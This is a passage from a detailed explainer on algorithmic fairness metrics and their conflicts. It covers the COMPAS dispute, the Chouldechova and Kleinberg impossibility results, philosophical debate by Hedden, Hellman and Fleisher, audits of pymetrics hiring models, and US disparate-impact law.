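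Researchers can measure the problem directly when they have both clean and corrupted labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted some labels and tested models that outline objects in pictures. As the corruption rose from 50% to 75% in a set of face images, the gap between groups measured against the corrupted labels narrowed from 11.4% to 10.0%. Measured against the clean labels, it widened from 5.5% to 17.0%, so anyone who chose the model with the smaller apparent gap would have picked the less fair one.

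Labels can also mislead when another model produces them. *False Confidence* (2026) scored a model's outlines of neck bones against expert labels and against labels from a similar model. With the automated labels, the gap between age groups was smaller but became statistically significant, because the two models' outlines matched each other more consistently than either model's matched the experts'.

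Despite these risks, *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fairness metrics often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. The hospital could measure it by examining a random sample of patients, including those the model did not flag. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it doesn't use the label, but it does not show how many ill patients the hospital is missing.

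### From the recommendation to the decision

The metrics so far describe the model's flags, but doctors decide who joins the programme. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out that even if the flags satisfy a metric, the decisions may not, unless people follow the model strictly.

Doctors can create a gap in true positive rates without considering anyone's group. Suppose they enrol only flagged patients who have had a recent check-up, and 95% of the ill flagged patients in A have had one, compared with 75% in B. They then enrol 380 of A's 500 ill patients and 120 of B's 200. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups for the flags, but 76% in A and 60% in B for the doctors' decisions.

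A recommendation that is fair by itself can make decisions less fair than they were without it. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) describe the final decision as the model's when the person complies and the person's own otherwise. Suppose that doctors working alone would enrol 70% of ill patients in A and 60% in B, and that the model flags 80% in each.

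| When doctors follow the model | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| For both groups | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Only for A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Only for B | 70% | 80% | 10 points, in favour of B |

Ge and colleagues worked out which recommendations can never widen the gap between the groups, no matter which patients the doctors follow them for. If all patients in a group are alike, the model must flag no more of A's ill patients than the doctors would enrol on their own and no fewer of B's, and its gap must be no larger than theirs. A model that flagged 65% of the ill patients in both groups would qualify, but it would find fewer of A's ill patients than the doctors do. The researchers prove that sometimes no model can be fair on its own, certain not to widen the gap, and more accurate than the person it advises, all at once.

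Conversely, a model that fails a metric may still improve decisions. If doctors alone would enrol 80% of ill patients in A and 50% in B, a model that flags 80% and 70% violates equal opportunity, but following it would cut the gap from 30 percentage points to 10. To find out which of these is happening, the hospital has to record both the model's recommendations and the doctors' decisions.

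## Why the metrics conflict and what failing one shows

The hospital's model in the previous section satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity but failed equalised odds. A dispute over a similar mixed result began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that the risk score COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The false negative rate in the table is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk.

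| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that this reliability mattered to judges, the main customers, but that the results were very different for defendants "wrongly classified as future criminals".

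*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when the correct figure was 36.2%. The mistake also affected the positive predictive values, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds. Some critics objected that a cut-off of 4 was too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the error rates differed by race across the whole range of cut-offs.

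### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Chouldechova also showed that both sides' figures follow from one equation. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. A model correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If a share PPV of its flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people for whom the event does not happen gives the false positive rate:

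FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the hospital example, the positive predictive value and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group. For group A, with a base rate of 50%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. For group B, with a base rate of 20%, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Only the first factor differs, so the whole gap comes from the base rates.

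The hospital can close this gap only by creating another. If it flagged 120 more healthy patients in B, the false positive rate would be 20% in both groups, but only half the flags in B would be correct. Or it could lower A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping 80% of the flags there correct, but by the formula it would then find only 20% of A's ill patients instead of 80%.

In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The formula splits this ratio into factors of 1.63 for the base rates, 0.85 for the slightly more reliable flags, and 1.38 for the higher true positive rate. The base rates explain much of the gap, but not all of it. Choosing a different threshold for each group could change the other two factors.

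In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within groups.
- People for whom the event happens have the same average score in both groups.
- People for whom it does not happen have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let *y* be the average score of people for whom the event happens and *x* the average score of everyone else. The average of a calibrated score equals the base rate, so *p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, which can be rearranged as

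*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. The hospital's three-level score is calibrated, so it must fail one of the other conditions. Healthy patients average 0.29 in group A and 0.08 in group B.

When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score will. A score that gives everyone the base rate meets them, but it is useless for telling people apart. The theorem also applies to risk estimates made by people, because it doesn't depend on the source of the scores.

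Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a related reason. A group's selection rate equals FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR), where *p* is its base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the model flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a proof that demographic parity alone forces a large error on at least one group when base rates differ. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points.

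### Almost satisfying several metrics

Few people would object to a gap of half a percentage point, so it matters how much the conflict shrinks when the metrics only have to be approximately equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score that nearly meets their three conditions must either predict almost perfectly or have groups with almost equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a simple bound, which for a calibrated score becomes

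difference in base rates × average error in one group ≤ *p* × *d*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *d*₀

Here *d*₁ is the gap between the groups' average scores among people for whom the event happens, *d*₀ is the gap among everyone else, and *p* is the other group's base rate. The average error is the average distance between the score and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. The weighted gap is at least 9 points if the base rates are 50% and 20% and the average error is 0.3, but the minimum falls to 0.4 points if the base rates are 22% and 20% and the average error is 0.2.

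*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes earlier experiments on 18 real-world datasets, in which researchers found many models that satisfied several conflicting fairness metrics at once if small gaps were allowed. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that satisfying the metrics together tends to get easier as models become more accurate. It also shows that the impossibility results for yes-or-no outcomes need not apply when a model predicts a quantity, such as a patient's costs.

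Chouldechova's formula can be used to estimate how much the metrics conflict for COMPAS. Suppose that, with the base rates in ProPublica's data, 61% of the people a model flagged in each group reoffended, and the model flagged 62% of the reoffenders in each group. Its false positive rates would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points. The gap would be smaller if the other two metrics could each differ by 5 points between the groups. If 63.5% of flagged Black defendants and 58.5% of flagged white defendants reoffended, and the model flagged 59.5% of Black reoffenders and 64.5% of white reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 36% and 30%, a gap of about 6.5 points before rounding.

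That is a large improvement, but COMPAS's actual true positive rates were 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants. Reversing that order would probably require a stricter threshold for Black defendants, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

Whether a gap between groups counts as small also depends on whether one measures it as a difference or a ratio, because a small difference between two low rates can be a large ratio. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) studies ratios instead of the more common differences.

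Other researchers change one of the theorem's assumptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the scores to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. Both requirements can sometimes be met, but when base rates differ, a positive decision will still be more reliable in one group than in the other. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a condition related to calibration, but weaker, that is compatible with equalised odds.

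*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people change their behaviour in response to a rule, some rules can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. Chouldechova's formula still holds, so an imperfect rule can do this only by making the groups' base rates equal. The paper proves that such rules exist in a model of behaviour, but it does not show that any court or lender has one.

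The conflict is therefore mild when base rates are close or predictions are very accurate. Neither was true of COMPAS in Broward County, and anyone who uses a score like it has to decide which metrics matter most.

### Hedden's coins

One way out is to argue that most of the metrics are not requirements of fairness in the first place. The philosopher Brian Hedden takes this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). The argument has three premises:

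1. If fairness requires a metric to be equal across groups, no perfectly fair algorithm can violate that requirement.
2. Suppose that people receive coins at random, and then go at random to room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. This algorithm is perfectly fair, because it ignores the room and uses only the relevant fact. No other method would predict better.
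3. The algorithm can violate every one of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, except calibration within groups.

So fairness does not require any of the other ten. To support the third premise, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. In Room A, 12 have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled.

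| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

These gaps arise because the coins in B have probabilities closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. The impossibility theorems do not explain the gaps, since the base rates are equal.

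Hedden thinks calibration may be a real requirement of fairness, because without it the same score would support different conclusions about people in different groups. But calibration can conflict with another plausible requirement, accepted by many people, that a fair algorithm should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. A calibrated score then has to depend on the room. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than give up calibration.

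Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object to the comparison. A coin's label describes that coin, while a person's risk score is based on data about other, similar people. They argue that equal error rates might be necessary for the second kind of prediction even if they are not for the first. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, replies that the example is easy to repair. If a factory makes coins in batches and labels each coin using past flips of others from the same batch, the algorithm still seems fair and the error rates still differ.

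This seems a good answer, but there is a larger difference between rooms and races. As Hedden acknowledges, nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and the room does not affect how a coin lands. One fair example is enough to prove that fairness does not strictly require equal error rates, but it is much less helpful for judging whether unequal error rates in a court are a reason to worry.

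Other philosophers reject the exception for calibration. Fleisher imagines a city where Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint. Because lead poisons children and removing it is fairly cheap, the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A house with a 10 is then more likely to have lead paint if its owner is Black than if its owner is white, so the score is not calibrated within groups, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. One could reply that Hedden's claim is about predictions, while giving every house a 10 is a decision to treat them all. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* uses the more ordinary case of hiring, arguing that people don't regard a hiring process as unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard.

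Fleisher also describes Eva's alternative, which requires the difference between groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Grant answers with the example of a credit score that overstates the risk of some Black applicants, whose risk is so far below the lender's limit that they all get loans anyway. The score fails Eva's test, but no one is denied a loan because of it.

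### Hellman's defence of error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a version of ProPublica's measure in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She begins by arguing that the two sides were measuring different things. Predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with a given score. Fairness usually concerns what the judge does, and error rates are more relevant to that.

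In an invented example, 100 people called Greens and 100 called Blues take a medical test. Of these, 66 Greens and 38 Blues are sick. The test identifies 60 of the sick Greens but also gives a positive result to 20 of the 34 healthy ones. It identifies only 16 of the sick Blues and gives a positive result to 5 of the 62 healthy ones. A positive result is right about 75% of the time in both groups, but most of the test's errors are healthy Greens called sick and sick Blues called healthy.

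Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so errors tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which a higher-risk score adds 12 months to a sentence. Under that policy, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 12 × (44.85% − 23.45%), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants who would not reoffend.

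One objection to Hellman is that belief and action are hard to separate, since judges act on what they believe, and an uncalibrated score gives them a reason to treat groups differently. The coin example is less of a problem for Hellman than it may seem. The ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though nothing unfair has happened, but Hellman claims only that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness. Hedden accepts that unequal ratios can be evidence of unfairness, but the two still disagree about how strong that evidence is.

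### People far from the threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are weak evidence about fairness because they depend on people the decision was never likely to affect. In their view, the least risky person a fair model flags should be equally risky in every group. In the small example below, a court jails everyone whose risk is above 50%, whatever their group.

| Risk of reoffending | Decision | People in group C | People in group D |
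|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Jail | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | Release | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | Release | 0 | 400 |

In both groups, the court jails 40 people who would not have reoffended. Group C has 100 people who would not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 40%. Group D has 480, including 380 very low-risk people, so its rate is 8%. The rates differ even though the court treats everyone with the same risk identically and the groups are identical near the threshold. To raise D's false positive rate to 40%, the court would also have to jail everyone in D with a 40% risk and about 97 people with a 5% risk.

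This shows that error rates can differ between groups even when a court treats equally risky people the same. But a person's estimated risk also depends on how much information the model has. If better information divided the 200 people in C into 100 with a 90% risk and 100 with a 10% risk, C's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 10%. A high error rate can therefore be a sign that a model has poor information about a group, which its developers may be able to fix.

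Unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. If so, a model that used race to decide how much weight to give housing would be more accurate for both groups. Hellman recommends this kind of fix and argues that American law is less of an obstacle to it than many developers assume.

The groups in Hedden's coin example also have equal base rates but very different spreads of risk, a combination Hedden suspects is rare among real groups. If so, unequal error rates are more suspicious when base rates are equal than when they differ, as they did in Broward County.

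### When the risks reflect past injustice

Treating equally risky people alike is a weaker defence if the risks are wrong or unjust. Court data record arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime. Hellman compares this with *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed out that police arrested more young men for drunk driving. Justice Brennan replied that officers might arrest a reckless young man but escort a young woman home.

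The risk estimates could also be accurate but reflect injustice. Fleisher attributes the difference in rearrest rates in Broward County to oppressive social structures, such as unequal economic opportunities or biased arrests. A score that reproduces this difference by wrongly rating more Black defendants as high risk would add a further injustice.

Hedden answers that the unfairness may then lie in society or in how courts use the score, and that the best remedy may be there too. Similarly, a congestion charge may be hard on poor drivers, but a city can keep the charge and cut their taxes. Hedden admits that such remedies are often politically impossible, and that the company selling a score usually has no power over them. In some of those cases, Hedden thinks there is good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm.

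Fleisher proposes treating failure on any metric as evidence of unfairness that further facts can outweigh or explain away, much as fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of murder but not proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how the decision affects people. For bail, Fleisher gives the false positive rate more weight than calibration. But a higher false positive rate among men would be much less troubling if the men wrongly flagged received free anger-management counselling, as in an example by Castro.

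This is probably the most useful account, but it supports a narrower conclusion about COMPAS than Fleisher draws. For a result to be evidence of unfairness, it should be more likely if the system is unfair than if it is fair. When base rates differ as much as they did in Broward County, even a carefully designed, calibrated score would usually have unequal error rates. The gap in COMPAS's error rates is therefore weak evidence of a fault in COMPAS, and better evidence that something outside it, such as policing or poverty, needs investigation.

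Fleisher also warns against changing a model just to make the evidence disappear. Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores until they were wrongly rated as high risk as often as Black defendants, but this would not have lowered the rate for Black defendants.

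## Audits of selection rates and what they miss

ProPublica could calculate error rates for COMPAS because court records showed who had been arrested again. Auditors of hiring tools rarely have such records, since nobody learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Most of these audits therefore compare only selection rates, the share of each group that a tool recommends.

### The four-fifths rule

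A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool recommends 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of *adverse impact*, a standard known as the four-fifths rule.

A low ratio can be due to chance. If a tool recommends 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is only 0.6, but two more recommendations would make the rates equal. Auditors therefore also use a significance test:

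z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *n*₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, *s*₂ and *n*₂ are the same figures for the other group, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the underlying rates were equal, z would be at least 1.96 or at most −1.96 about 5% of the time. In the example with 20 applicants, z is only 0.9.

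With enough applicants, even a trivial gap in selection rates is statistically significant. If a tool recommends 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the z-statistic for the difference is 4.5, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.98. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

The rule is lenient when a tool recommends almost everyone. If it recommends 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, although the second group's rejection rate is five times as high.

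### How pooling hides a disparity

The result also depends on which applications the auditor counts together. In this invented example, one vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Group W recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio of the less selected group | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 0.60 (B) | 5.7 |
| Job 2 | 250 of 500 (50%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 0.91 (W) | 1.8 |
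| Both jobs pooled | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 512 of 1,000 (51%) | 0.93 (B) | 1.7 |

The pooled figures pass both tests, but the figures for the first job clearly fail. If group B had been recommended for that job at group W's rate, 48 more of its members would have got a recommendation. Pooling hides this because most of group B applied for the second job, where they did slightly better than group W.

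Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% from each group for another. If 800 people in group W apply for the first job and 200 for the second, and the numbers are reversed for group B, the pooled rates are 52% for W and 28% for B, a ratio of 0.54. An auditor who saw only the pooled figures would blame the tool for a difference in where people applied.

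### What one vendor's records showed

Bommasani and colleagues ran both kinds of analysis on records covering 1,746 positions from pymetrics, a hiring-algorithm company. Pooled across all positions, the selection rates give impact ratios of 0.90 for Black applicants, 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, so every group passes.

They then tested each position separately. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5% or less.

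| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, 26% of all their applications. If the models had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of the applications would have passed. That is 29 for every 100, so the typical gap at these positions was much larger than the pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points. The equivalent shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications.

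Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, although 17% of the positions showed adverse impact after correction. Sex made much less difference than race. Adverse impact against women appeared in 17 positions, and against men in one.

Two common descriptions of these results go beyond the evidence. The study has no data on how the same employers would have screened applicants without pymetrics, so it cannot show that such tools increase racial bias. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers themselves, nevertheless concludes that they do. Nobody measured the applicants' qualifications either, yet PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026)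 describes the roughly 40,000 lost recommendations as belonging to qualified candidates.

### Why earlier audits found no problem

Two earlier studies had reported good results for pymetrics. The company's own researchers found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny, but they had pooled all the applications. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

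Both findings are compatible with the later one. A vendor can only constrain a model using the data it has at the time, and the people who later apply for a particular job may differ from the people in that data. Auditing the training process therefore can't replace auditing the recommendations that real applicants receive.

Even the position-by-position audit missed many applicants, since about 60% of all applicants had no recorded race. This was partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and for Black applicants they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions. They expect the true number of affected applications to be higher than their count. The true share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because applicants who report their race may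 differ from those who don't.

### People rejected everywhere

An impact ratio for one position cannot show whether the same people are rejected for every position they apply to, which Bommasani and colleagues call *systemic rejection*. Among applicants assessed by pymetrics models, 10% of those who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The second figure is less reliable because it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

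Some people would be rejected every time even if the decisions were unrelated. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, four independent decisions would all be rejections about 3% of the time (0.418⁴). The researchers calculated the expected rate of systemic rejection from each position's own rejection rate, and found more than expected for every number of applications.

One cause is that employers sometimes used the same model. The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, and such a model would give an applicant's stored game results the same score each time. But few people applied to two employers with the same model, so most of the excess must come from different models that tend to favour the same people.

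For comparison, the researchers used data from Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection there was close to what independent decisions would produce (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of relying on a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ability, whereas the fictitious applicants had résumés designed to be about equally appealing. If several competent recruiters independently assess a weak applicant, they will probably all say no. Each fictitious résumé also generally went to only one position, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat similar résumés as the same person. The excess shows that outcomes at pymetrics were correlated, but not how much of the correlation comes from sharing a vendor.

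Applying more widely helps, though less than applicants might expect. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. In a simulation of people applying to a plausible range of jobs, the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Changing only the name

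Selection rates compare different people, so they can't show whether an applicant would have done better as a member of another group. Researchers test this by making two versions of an application that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and comparing the results.

Researchers first used the method on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Bommasani and colleagues report that in the larger study by Kline and colleagues, applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination for 7% of positions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.6% at pymetrics, because Kline and colleagues changed the names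 on similar résumés, while the pymetrics study compared the success rates of real people.

The two methods can therefore give different results for the same tool. A pymetrics model scores games without using applicants' names, so changing the name would have no effect, even for the 82 positions with adverse impact. Conversely, a tool could mark down applicants with Black-sounding names but still pass the four-fifths rule if the Black applicants for a job were unusually well qualified.

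Language models are easy to test this way because a researcher can submit thousands of near-identical résumés without arousing suspicion. The results have been mixed.

- Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%.
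- An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, asked chatbot models to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men got lower ones. The researchers estimate that this could change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview each candidate. In realistic hiring prompts, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates.

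In Isley and colleagues' 2026 study of admissions, the model trained on unaltered scores also favoured the female versions of applications.

These studies don't establish that developers overcorrected after 2024. The researchers used different models, names and jobs, and ranking texts by similarity is a different task from scoring a résumé or choosing whom to interview. An and colleagues found an advantage for women and a disadvantage for Black men in the same experiment, so there may be no single direction of bias to explain. A fair test of change over time would give each new generation of models the same résumés and instructions.

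Karvonen and Marks also show why results from a simple prompt may not predict what a deployed tool will do. In simple prompts, a short instruction against discrimination removed the bias. The bias appeared when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models also inferred race from cues such as the college a candidate had attended, which a test that changes only names would miss.

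The effect of a bias also depends on the cut-off. If changing a name lowers every score by 2 points and the cut-off is 70, the change alters the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise have scored between 70 and 72. The same bias could be almost harmless at one employer and serious at another that has many applicants near the cut-off. A recruiter may then follow or overrule the model's recommendation, so it only partly determines who gets an interview. An employer would learn more by repeating the test with its own prompt, cut-off and applicants' résumés.

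### Disparate impact in US federal law

Adverse impact is not automatically illegal in the United States. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a claim of disparate impact has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
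3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The pymetrics findings are relevant mainly to the first step. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the models picked good workers or whether a less discriminatory model was available.

The government now wants to make all three steps harder for workers. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that the existing guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. Under the opinion's reading, workers must show that the practice itself caused the disparity and provide specific evidence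 of an equally effective alternative. Employers only have to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.

For a screening model, the change to the second step probably matters most. A vendor's logs can show that the model produced the disparity, since they record its recommendations before any recruiter intervenes. But if a test is presumed to be job-related, an employer has much less reason to check whether its scores predict good work. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes that under the Civil Rights Act, the question to ask of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that traditional civil rights law is one of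 the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions.

The opinion also asserts that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group. The pymetrics data offer limited support for this claim. After correction, about 89% of the positions tested for Black applicants did not show adverse impact. However, some had too few applicants to detect a real gap, and a position that passed for one group could fail for another.

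Federal agencies had started to scale back disparate-impact enforcement before the opinion. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that an executive order in April 2025 directed them to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its hiring rules. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to finalise its withdrawal of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, which would not stop other agencies from applying them.

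The EEOC also wants to stop collecting the yearly workforce demographic reports that tens of thousands of private employers must submit (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). These reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they could not have revealed the disparities at pymetrics. Ending them would still remove one way for regulators to decide which employers to investigate.

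Workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law despite the DOJ opinion, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

### New York City, California and the Workday case

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools. Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an audit less than a year old, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

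The city's guidance also allows the kind of pooling that hid the disparities at pymetrics. Vendors may give an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official worked example appears to merge all of it into one calculation. They recommend calculating a separate ratio for each position. This would require more demographic data than many employers collect, since ratios based on a few dozen applicants are unreliable.

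Few audits are available to examine. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The published ratios are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have more reason to conclude that the law does not apply to them.

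Enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 report, New York's state comptroller reviewed 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already checked. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible ones.

California relies on liability instead of compulsory audits. State regulations in force since October 2025 apply existing discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Employers do not have to test their tools for bias, but a court can consider whether they did and what they found. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that legislators were working on further testing and transparency requirements for developers as well as employers.

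The most closely watched lawsuit is against Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023. He alleges that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

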